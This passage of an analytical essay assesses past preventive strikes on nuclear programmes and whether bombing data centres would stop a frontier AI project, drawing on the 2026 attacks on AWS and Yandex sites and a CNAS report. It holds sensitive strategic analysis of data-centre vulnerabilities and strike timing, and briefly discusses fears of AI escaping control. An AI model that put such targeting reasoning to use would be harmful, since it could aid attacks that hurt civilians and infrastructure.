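The strike might also have missed some of the plutonium. North Korea may already have extracted a small amount. Mazarr, who later criticised MAIM, said in The Wilson Quarterly's *North Korea's Nuclear 'Threat'* that this amount would fit inside a football and that American officials had no idea where it was.

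Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang and arranged a deal in which North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for aid, including two reactors of a safer type. Earlier that year, the Heritage Foundation's *North Korea's Nuclear Threat Challenges the World and Tests America's Resolve* had warned that a larger reactor might soon produce enough plutonium for about six bombs a year. The freeze prevented that and lasted nearly a decade. But those who said restraint would end in a North Korean bomb were right, though North Korea did not test one until 2006. Restraint in 1994 also meant accepting a deal rather than doing nothing.

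### Can survivors judge restraint?

None of these decisions led to a nuclear war, but that does not show that restraint was right every time, because a bad enough outcome would have left fewer people alive to call it a mistake.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the risk that a rival's bomb leads to a catastrophic war is either 10% or 50%, and nobody knows which. Decades of peace are 1.8 times as likely at 10% as at 50%, so they are evidence for the lower figure. But if the war would kill half of all future historians, a typical surviving historian should shift the odds towards 10% by a factor of only about 1.4. If it would kill all of them, every historian looks back on peace whichever figure is true, so on this reasoning the peace is not evidence for either figure. Philosophers disagree about that last step, and some think survival is still evidence.

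The long peace is some evidence that restraint toward the Soviet Union was wise, because a nuclear war in 1950 would have left many people alive to record it. Survival is weaker evidence for restraint toward a threat that could cause human extinction, because nobody would be left to record a failure. The case for force also lacks evidence, because the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in 1948 and nobody can observe what would have happened if it had.

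Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early atomic period as a single observation that one large shock could have changed. They recommend studying how people made their decisions instead of relying on the result. By that standard, restraint towards China looks best, because officials wrote down in advance why they could tolerate a Chinese bomb, and they were mostly right. Restraint towards the Soviet Union looks sensible but lucky, since it rested partly on a bad estimate of how long the Soviets would take to build a bomb. In Korea, officials expected a war to do enormous damage, and a deal was available.

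In all these cases, a government that held back could still deter its rival after the rival had the bomb. That gives some reason for restraint if the fear is a foreign government whose AI obeys it. However, Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more powerful AI stops adding to a country's advantage, whereas more nuclear weapons stop doing so once the country can survive an attack and retaliate. If nobody controls the AI, there may be no one to deter.

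## What have attacks on weapons programmes achieved?

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks by states on nuclear sites or materials in countries without nuclear weapons between 1941 and about 2011. It is fairly easy to find out whether an attack wrecked a building, but much harder to say how long it delayed a bomb, because the delay depends on what the target government would have done without the attack and on what it did next.

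### Norway's heavy water

German physicists needed heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, for the kind of reactor they had chosen. Their only large source was a plant at Vemork in occupied Norway, and the Allies set out to cut off the supply in case Germany was building a bomb. The first raid, in November 1942, failed when the commandos' gliders crashed. The Germans shot the survivors, bringing the number of dead to 41.

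On the night of 27 February 1943, Norwegian commandos trained in Britain got inside the plant and destroyed its production cells without killing anyone. The Germans had it running again within months. That November, American aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it. The raid killed about 20 Norwegian civilians and, by Fuhrmann's account, set production back by a few more months. Germany then tried to move the remaining heavy water by rail and ferry. On 20 February 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry *Hydro* on Lake Tinn, killing 14 Norwegians and 4 Germans. They knew civilians would be on board and had asked London to confirm the order.

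The campaign probably did not delay a German bomb. German leaders had decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb programme, and their physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, although a shortage of heavy water was one of the reasons. The Allies did not know that Germany was far from building a bomb. Their decision to attack was reasonable given what they feared, but it killed civilians on the ferry.

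### The dispute over Osirak

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. The attack took less than two minutes and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, believed that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several atomic bombs and used them on Israel.

Begin had some reason for alarm, because in 1975 Saddam had publicly called the purchase a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Fields reports in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* that Israel said the raid had set Iraq back by at least a decade, and that a later prime minister, Ehud Barak, put the delay at up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, argued that even a shorter delay was enough, because Saddam had no bomb when he lost the 1991 war over Kuwait and the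 inspections that followed ended his chance of getting one.

Jeremy Tamsett, a nonproliferation researcher, gives the most careful defence. A bomb's explosive core needs either plutonium, which reactors can produce, or enriched uranium. Machines such as centrifuges enrich uranium by raising the share of the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Tamsett argues that losing the Osirak reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enrichment, which proved so difficult that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later.

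Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that the reactor could have supplied a bomb. Estimates of how much plutonium it could produce varied widely. The most advanced bomb designs need about 5 kilograms, so the estimates imply the following minimum times to make enough for one bomb, assuming that Iraq ran the reactor for this purpose and nobody noticed.

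| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 2 to 3 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq, in 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

Someone probably would have noticed an attempt to divert plutonium from the reactor. French technicians worked there every day, and international inspectors visited regularly. Reiter reports that diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 separate movements of highly radioactive rods. The diversion would also have used far more fuel than normal research, and France, which supplied the fuel, could have stopped sending it.

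Critics also point to what Iraq did after the raid. Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, from detention, told him that Iraq needed a weapon to deter Israel, and had him work in secret. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was a ruin while the secret work went on elsewhere. Reiter writes that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Those figures may be too high, because they appear to come from Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist whom other insiders accused of exaggerating.

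Soon after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, a State Department assessment of 17 August 1981 judged that the raid had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in a bomb. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) quotes the assessment. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes a similar finding from the American team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion. Betts's *The Osirak Fallacy* (2006) goes further, arguing that there is no evidence the attack delayed Iraq's programme and that it may have accelerated the programme.

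*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) used new Iraqi sources and found that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. According to an article quoted in Media Matters' *WSJ distorts Osirak strike outcome*, Iraq had no organisation, staff or budget dedicated to getting a bomb before June 1981. This conflicts with a story that Saddam ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build one, but that story also comes from Hamza.

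Her verdict fits the evidence better than the simpler claims on either side. Tamsett's case depends on an output three times Israel's own estimate, and on Iraq hiding the work from the French. The claim that the raid sped up Iraq's programme is also uncertain, because Iraq had been at war with Iran since 1980 and might have expanded the programme anyway. Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. That is later than the worst case for Osirak, but the new programme was much larger and no inspector knew about it. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* applies to the raid what the political scientist Scott Silverstone calls the preventive war paradox, in which a military operation succeeds but leaves the attacker less safe.

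Iraq did not get its bomb, but the main reason was that Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990, before the programme was finished.

### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

During the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft bombed Iraqi nuclear sites. Fuhrmann notes that many bombs missed, and that some sites escaped attack because the United States did not know they existed.

The ceasefire after the 1991 Gulf War required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes under international supervision, with sanctions in place until it did. Inspectors uncovered a large secret enrichment programme and learned that, after invading Kuwait, Iraq had begun a crash effort to make a bomb from reactor fuel it already had. France had delivered some of that fuel for the Osirak reactor, and the fuel had survived the Israeli raid.

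Over the next seven years inspectors supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. They demolished Iraq's main bomb-design site and a factory that had made anthrax. Iraq obstructed them throughout, and in January 1993 the United States punished it by firing cruise missiles at an enrichment plant. The attack considerably damaged that part of the programme.

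This was disarmament by force, since Iraq let inspectors in only because it had lost a war and was under sanctions. But the bombing helped mainly by getting the inspectors in, and the inspectors did most of the disarming. They could follow documents, question scientists and return the next week.

Weapons inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before four days of American and British air strikes, and Iraq kept them out for nearly four years. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They relied partly on aluminium tubes that were meant for artillery rockets, and on a defector who had invented a story about mobile germ laboratories. Inspectors returned that November. By March 2003 they had reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and had asked for more time.

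The United States and its allies invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003. American search teams later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed nearly all its chemical weapons in 1991. A presidential commission found that American intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

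Saddam was partly responsible for the mistake. He had destroyed many weapons in secret without keeping proper records, and he wanted Iran to think he might still have some. That made it very hard to prove that he had none left. The intelligence agencies had also missed a real programme before 1991, which made them less willing in 2002 to believe that Iraq had nothing. A government that had once missed a rival's dangerous AI project could easily overcorrect in the same way.

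### Syria's reactor

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a nearly finished reactor at al-Kibar in eastern Syria, which North Korea had helped to build. Syria published no death toll, and reports that North Korean workers died there remain unconfirmed. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and never rebuilt the reactor.

Israel's 2007 raid on a Syrian reactor is the strongest example in favour of a strike. Syria still has no nuclear weapons. Civil war broke out there in 2011, and Islamic State captured the area around the site in 2014, so a working reactor might have become a danger to other countries too. Israel also kept quiet about the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate.

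Nobody knows how close Syria was to a bomb, however. American intelligence had not found the separate plant that Syria would have needed to extract plutonium. Israel also risked war by attacking. *The Begin Doctrine*, a paper from the Israeli security institute INSS, lists retaliation, up to all-out war, among the dangers of such strikes. It also warns that an attacker may miss better options that would have appeared later, as they did when Libya abandoned its nuclear programme.

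### Sabotage and assassination in Iran

Iran's programme was much larger than Syria's, and its enemies began with covert methods. Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, ruined about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and killed nobody. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has admitted making it.

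Officials in the Obama administration estimated that Stuxnet had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. Some outside experts thought the delay was much shorter, because Iran replaced the broken centrifuges within months and its total output of enriched uranium kept rising. Stuxnet is the closest precedent for the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to threaten. At best it slowed the work, and it was useless as a signal because the Iranians seem to have thought for a long time that their equipment was faulty.

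Between 2010 and 2012, attackers also killed at least four Iranian scientists and engineers. In November 2020 they killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier weapons work. Iran blamed Israel. No good estimate exists of how long these killings delayed the programme. A programme that employs thousands of people can replace lost expertise more easily, though the loss of a few experienced bomb designers may matter a great deal.

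Within days of Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to enrich more uranium and limit inspections. In April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz that it also blamed on Israel, Iran began enriching uranium to 60% purity, close to the 90% used in weapons. Iran had other reasons to do this, since the United States had abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal and Iran wanted leverage in talks. But the sabotage did not frighten Iran into stopping, and the 60% uranium is now the most dangerous part of its programme.

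### The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025 and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. The United States attacked the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan on 22 June. The twelve-day war killed more than a thousand people in Iran and about thirty in Israel. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's programme. A leaked early American assessment estimated that they had delayed it by only a few months, and the Pentagon later put the delay at up to two years.

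Eight months after the ceasefire, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again. They killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and other top officials. Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) reports that Trump cited preventing an Iranian bomb as a major reason for this war too. During the war, Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf.

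The strongest evidence that the bombing worked comes from Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA. On 27 October 2026 he told the UN Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any of the damaged sites since June 2025. The plants the agency knows about have therefore lost at least sixteen months of production, and the loss is still growing.

Before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. If enriched further, this would be enough for about ten bombs, by the IAEA's yardstick of about 42 kilograms per bomb. Inspectors should check such material every month, but Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that they have been unable to verify it since the bombing began. The only Iranian site they have inspected since then is the Bushehr power station. Iran says that monitoring cannot resume while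 the American president keeps threatening to attack its nuclear sites.

Iran may also have an enrichment plant that nobody has bombed. On 12 June 2025 it told the IAEA about a new plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on the 13th, but Israel attacked that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report of November 2026 in which the agency said it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that the attackers hit. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) describes similar alarm about another site, Pickaxe Mountain, which Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike.

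The attacks badly damaged Iran's ability to enrich more uranium, and left outsiders unable to say what it is doing with the uranium it has. In June, Western officials reportedly thought Iran was more likely to pursue a bomb secretly than it had been before the first strikes (The Yeshiva World, *Western Analysts*, 2026). In July, American intelligence judged that continued strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's demands (Asharq Al-Awsat, *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position*, 2026). By late August, Iran was still disrupting shipping in the Strait of Hormuz and the war was draining American military stocks (Ben Ari, *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted*, 2026).

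It is too early for a final judgement on the strikes on Iran. If Iran never builds a bomb, they may look like a success despite the harm they did, and if it builds one from the missing uranium, they will look worse than the attack on Osirak. The bombing has not settled the matter, since the country that said it had destroyed the programme went to war over it again within a year.

### What the statistics add

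The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied when states attack nuclear programmes. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. This usefully includes attacks that never happened. India, for example, repeatedly considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s.

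Fuhrmann and Kreps then tested statistically which features made a state more likely to attack or consider attacking. Three stood out: a history of violent conflict between the two countries, a highly autocratic target, and sharply different foreign policies. Neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. Another team later reran the analysis of past conflict with the original data and got the same result. This confirms the calculation, but the list of cases may be incomplete because governments keep many such plans secret.

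Fear of the consequences does affect individual decisions about whether to attack, even if the statistical finding about deterrence doesn't show it. According to Fuhrmann's own survey, India held back partly because it feared condemnation, and the United States spared China and North Korea partly because of the likely military costs. The statistics may miss this because they count a state that only considers an attack the same as one that carries it out.

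Their other study examines whether attacks work by comparing 16 of them from 1942 to 2007. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) summarises its lessons. Peacetime strikes delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks did worse, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. The successful strikes came long before the target was close to having a bomb, when an attacker's legal case is weakest.

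Using force only as a last resort has a serious problem, because by the time a government has good evidence of danger, it probably can no longer destroy the programme in a single attack.

The data include only two peacetime strikes, on Osirak and al-Kibar. Israel carried out both, each against a single unfinished reactor. Two cases are too few to separate the effects of the attacker, the target and luck. Governments also tend to attack when they expect to succeed, so the past success rate probably overstates the chance of success against harder targets. Every estimate of delay depends on a guess about what would have happened without the attack, which is what the dispute over Osirak is about.

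In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran less likely than the news coverage implied, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The two countries exchanged missile and air strikes in 2024, so the attack in June 2025 fits Fuhrmann and Kreps's theory better than their forecast. They also predicted that an attack would do limited good because Iran's sites were dispersed, some might be secret, and Iranian experts could rebuild without foreign help. They were right about dispersal and secrecy but have so far been wrong about rebuilding, at least at the sites outsiders can see.

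### When an attack buys time

Attacks delayed weapons programmes the most when a programme depended on a single known site, as at Osirak and al-Kibar but not in Iran. An AI project that needed one enormous data centre would also meet this condition, and the building would be easier to find than a centrifuge plant in a tunnel, but the largest developers already have several sites.

Attacks also worked better when the target depended on foreign suppliers. France did not rebuild Osirak, and Syria could not replace its reactor alone. This condition holds better for AI than it did for Iran, because the chip supply is so concentrated. A country that lost its chips and could not buy more would struggle to rebuild. The condition fails if the suppliers side with the target, or if the target is the United States, which has more influence over them than anyone else.

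The effect of an attack also depends on how advanced the programme is. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that a state with little nuclear technology may give up after an attack because starting again would be too expensive. A state that has already mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and may decide that it needs a bomb to prevent the next attack. The leading AI developers are already advanced, so a strike would work less well against them than against newcomers, which are the least likely to reach superintelligence first.

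In Iran, the attackers destroyed buildings but could not account for a few hundred kilograms of uranium. An AI project's model weights and its researchers' knowledge are even harder to account for because, unlike uranium, they can be copied.

An attacker that destroyed an AI project's data centre would need inspections to find out whether the work had resumed elsewhere. Iraq accepted weapons inspectors after its crushing defeat in 1991, while Iran, which has suffered badly but has not surrendered, refuses them. China or the United States would be even less likely to admit foreign inspectors after an attack, unless both had already agreed to inspections under a treaty.

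The value of a delay also depends on what happens during it. During the delays that followed the strikes, Saddam invaded Kuwait, and Syria fell into civil war. Neither event had anything to do with the strikes. A delay in AI development would also lose value because training keeps getting more efficient. At the recent pace, a developer delayed by two years could get the same result with about a ninth of the computing it had lost, and in a smaller building. Uranium enrichment has never become more efficient at anything like that rate.

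## Would destroying a data centre stop an AI project?

### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

Data centres have already been attacked in two wars in 2026. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three sites belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. Fortune (2026) reported that drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates directly and that another came down near one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and the water used to put out the fires did further damage. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that around 60 AWS services were down in the region.

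Cloud companies plan for the loss of a building. AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres with their own power, so customers can keep running in one zone if another fails. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that this arrangement failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once.

In September AWS announced that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" that customers had kept only in one of its three Emirati zones. Its Bahrain region was in effect offline too, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups, or from copies they could still reach. Six months after the attack, AWS was still replacing equipment and promised an update "in the coming months". Lack of money is very unlikely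 to explain the delay, since Amazon had committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026. The war is a more likely reason, because few companies would hurry to install new servers where drones might strike again.

Iran has also threatened a site built for advanced AI. Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster designed to draw one gigawatt, is the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named the cluster as a potential target and showed its supposed location on a map, but they have not attacked it. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables in the Gulf would be targets if the fighting resumed.

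### Yandex's sites in Russia

In late September, Russian strikes damaged at least six Ukrainian data centres. Moscow claimed that such sites were supporting Ukraine's armed forces. Ukraine responded in October with drone strikes on Yandex, often called Russia's Google. After the first strike, the company's network connectivity fell to around 70% of normal (Antoniuk, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*, 2026). Within days, drones had hit three of its six data centres. Two shut down completely and the third lost part of its infrastructure.

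Antoniuk's *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (2026) describes people struggling to read email, book taxis, order food and pay for things. Some voice assistants stopped answering. Yandex's cloud business had about 64,000 customers, and the company arranged for rival cloud providers to take some of them. It also rewrote its terms of service so that it would not be liable for failures caused by drone strikes.

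Yandex had restored the main functions of all its services by 29 October, three weeks after the first strike, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). But in November the company said it had permanently lost 2.84% of its cloud customers' data, because the equipment was too badly damaged and the affected customers had no backups on the platform (Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026)).

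The three sites also housed the supercomputers on which Yandex trains its AI models, and accounts conflict on whether these were damaged. Euronews' headline, *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026), presented the harm to Russian AI as fact, and Udinmwen's *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration* (2026) described the machines as damaged. Yandex says that all three were unharmed, that it has moved them to safer places and that they will train models again (The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026)). The company has an interest in saying so, and no outsider seems to have checked, but lying would be risky because customers will notice if the machines never come back.

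None of these attacks was an attempt to halt frontier AI. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. Ukraine wanted to retaliate and put pressure on the Russian economy (Benson 2026, *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*). Most of the sites ran ordinary cloud services. Russia is also far behind the leaders in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* predicted that the strikes would set back Russia's own efforts but have minimal effect on the global race.

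The sites were also small. The three Yandex data centres had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, roughly a ninth of the capacity of New Carlisle, the largest AI data centre. The attacks of 2026 are good evidence that drones can put a large data centre out of service for months. But nobody has tried this against a leading AI project, so the attacks are poor evidence about whether it would stop one.

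### What survives

A strike can destroy chips, electrical equipment and the building around them. Stargate UAE's price is $30 billion for a gigawatt, and at that rate replacing a site the size of New Carlisle would cost even more. That would be a serious loss for almost any company, though the largest could afford to rebuild.

The model itself is much harder to destroy than the data centre. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Developers also save copies of a model during training, so a run that stops halfway can resume from the last copy. If that copy is also stored somewhere else, a strike would erase only the small amount of training done since it was saved.

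The attacks of 2026 give direct evidence that copies protect data. Yandex said that customers who used its backup tools "did not lose any data" (Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*). By early December it had also restored access to 99.99% of the files on its consumer storage service (Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026)). In the Gulf, too, the customers who permanently lost data were those who had kept it in one place. A company is very unlikely to keep the only copy of its most valuable model in one building, although it might keep very few copies for strict security.

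The staff would probably also survive, and keep their knowledge, unless the attacker set out to kill them. Other people already have the published research. A project that lost its computers would therefore be in a much better position than when it began, because its staff would know which experiments had worked.

The timing of a strike therefore matters a great deal. A strike before training can deprive a project of the means to build its model, and one during training can interrupt the work. After training, the dangerous model already exists and may have been copied. Just holding a two-terabyte model in memory takes about 25 H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each. Destroying a huge data centre at that stage would slow an intelligence recursion by sharply reducing how many copies could run at once, but it would not get rid of the model.

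### How long would the delay last?

The length of the delay depends on what the attacker destroys and what the owner has left. Industry sources told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that replacing Yandex's damaged chips and servers could take up to six months, and an analyst expected the job to be slow and expensive because of a worldwide shortage of AI chips (Meduza's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drone strikes* (2026)). Those sources were guessing in the week of the attacks. Russia also has to get around export controls to buy the equipment, which a Western company would not.

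Securing power can take longer. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that getting electricity and a grid connection takes years in some parts of the United States, even though the country is among the fastest at this. Some developers build their own power plants to avoid the wait, but those need turbines and gas, which are also in short supply. In the Emirates, where the government was eager for the project, work on Stargate UAE began in 2025 and the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026.

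From these figures one can make a rough estimate.

| What the project loses | What it has to do | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| One site, with similar computing elsewhere | Move the work and take chips away from customers | Days to weeks |
| Power or cooling, with the chips intact | Repair the site or move the chips | Weeks to months |
| Most of its chips, with building and power usable | Buy and install new ones | Six months or more |
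| Its only large site | Find or build another, with power | One to three years |
| Its only large site, under an effective chip embargo | Smuggle chips or make its own | Several years, perhaps indefinitely |

The ranges are judgements, and the upper ends are especially uncertain. They also cover only one attack. An attacker could strike again each time the owner rebuilt, which would lengthen the delay but require a long air campaign.

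The first row probably describes the leading American companies best. They run models for many millions of users as well as training new ones, so in an emergency a company could cut off some users to free chips for training. It would lose revenue and anger its customers, but a government that thought the race was vital might order it anyway. The bottom rows fit a newcomer with one big cluster, or a country that the chip-making states have agreed not to supply.

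An embargo can therefore matter more than the strike that comes before it. If the target can still buy more chips, the strike mostly causes a financial loss. The Council on Foreign Relations expected the loss of Yandex's supercomputers to hurt because they use Nvidia A100 chips, an American design that Russia cannot easily replace. If the machines did survive, Russia was lucky to avoid that loss.

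### Big, hot and hard to move

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, data centres are vulnerable because they are large, their locations are fixed and their systems depend on one another. Traditional data centres average about 100,000 square feet, and those for frontier AI can be much larger. The first plan for the campus in Abu Dhabi covered ten square miles. Air defences can't easily protect an area that large from cheap drones, and an owner can't move a data centre in a crisis as an air force can move its bombers.

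Heat also makes large sites easier to find. Nearly all the electricity that chips use ends up as heat, so a one-gigawatt data centre has to get rid of about a gigawatt of heat continuously. Building it underground may protect it well, but the heat must still be released, so the site may be easy to find.

The chips are easier to move than the buildings. Brookings says an H100 is portable enough to smuggle, and Yandex says it had moved all three supercomputers by 26 October, less than three weeks after the first strike. A government that announces its redline and then gives a warning, as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, allows the owner time to move some of its chips and copy its models. The warning may still be worth giving, because it could make the strike unnecessary, but if the other side does not back down, the strike will achieve less. Moving the chips of a one-gigawatt site would be slow,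 though, and the owner could not use them until it found another gigawatt of power elsewhere.

### Spreading out

The owners have already begun to adapt. The Emirates is quietly revising the plan for its AI campus, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The first phase will go ahead with extra protection from air attack, but the rest will probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of a single campus. Officials are considering interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, with the most sensitive systems inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's details.

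Yandex has responded similarly. It is spreading its cloud computing over new, separate sites in the Russian regions, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026), and Tom's Hardware describes the new zones as secret. Faced with drones, the owners did the opposite of what MAIM's supporters advise and began making their sites harder to attack, much as Iraq did after Osirak.

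Brookings warns that the available ways to harden a data centre are costly and may not reliably stop a long campaign by swarms of cheap drones, or protect the power supply outside the fence. Spreading the computing across many sites is probably a better defence, because an attacker has to find and hit many places. But it slows AI training, because chips working on one model have to exchange results constantly, and those exchanges take longer over distance.

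Developers can now train a model across several data centres, despite the drawbacks. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model this way, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict research on the technique. The intelligence recursion, which is the most widely feared stage, may be the easiest to disperse, because using thousands of AIs to do research mostly means running finished models. The AIs can work in separate buildings with ordinary connections between them, as human researchers do, although any large training run they propose would still need a big cluster or several well-connected ones.

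### Fewer chips for the same result

Better methods also shrink the target. Suppose a strike leaves a project with a fraction *f* of its computing power, and the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor *g* each year. Even if the project never buys another chip, better methods will make up for the loss after

log(1/*f*) / log(*g*) years.

If methods improve threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a project that loses half its computing power makes up the loss in about seven and a half months. A project that loses nine-tenths needs about two years and one month. If methods improved tenfold a year, the first project would need less than four months and the second would need one year.

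Methods may now be improving faster than threefold. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which would fit this, although more computing power could explain part of the change. If methods are improving faster, a strike would delay a project by less than the threefold figure implies.

However, researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips. A project that has lost nine-tenths of its computing will improve its methods more slowly, unless it can copy what others publish or steal what they don't. The formula therefore underestimates the setback to a project that was far ahead of everyone else, though it is about right for one that was following close behind.

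It also measures only how long the project takes to regain its old position, and its rivals will have advanced by then. That delay may be enough for a government that fears domination and only needs the target to fall behind, but not for one that fears losing control of AI, because the project that was second will now lead and may be no more careful. The target could fall behind quickly. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months. If the trend holds, a site that breaks the record today will have half the capacity of the largest one seven months from now.

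To stop every AI project, an attacker would have to destroy or disable most of the world's AI chips. An attack on every site that Epoch AI had located would leave 85% of the chips, about 17 million, untouched, though intelligence agencies surely know of more sites. Many of the buildings hit would also hold hospital records and people's email.

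## Could a strike on an AI project start a war?

Most leading AI projects belong to companies in the United States or China, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report examines how the US and Chinese governments might act if AGI were close or already existed, without predicting whether or when it will arrive.

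### What Stokes recommended

Stokes considers the possibility that China makes a surprise breakthrough and gets close to AGI before the United States. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) quotes some of the options Stokes lists. A country that had fallen behind could sabotage the leader's systems "either through physical infiltration or offensive cyber operations". Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He also considers military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, possibly before it is finished. He rates strikes as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* opens with this judgement.

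The report recommends an exercise to work out at what point, and by what means, Washington could try to block a Chinese AGI project, but it does not recommend attacking China. Its nine recommendations also include opening diplomatic channels with China, tracking the inputs to AGI, and preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first.

Wilkins therefore goes too far in describing Stokes's idea as simply bombing the competition. The headline has some basis, because Stokes does want agencies to work out which sites they would attack, with which weapons, and what intelligence would justify it. But this is a call for planning, which governments also do for many wars they hope to avoid.

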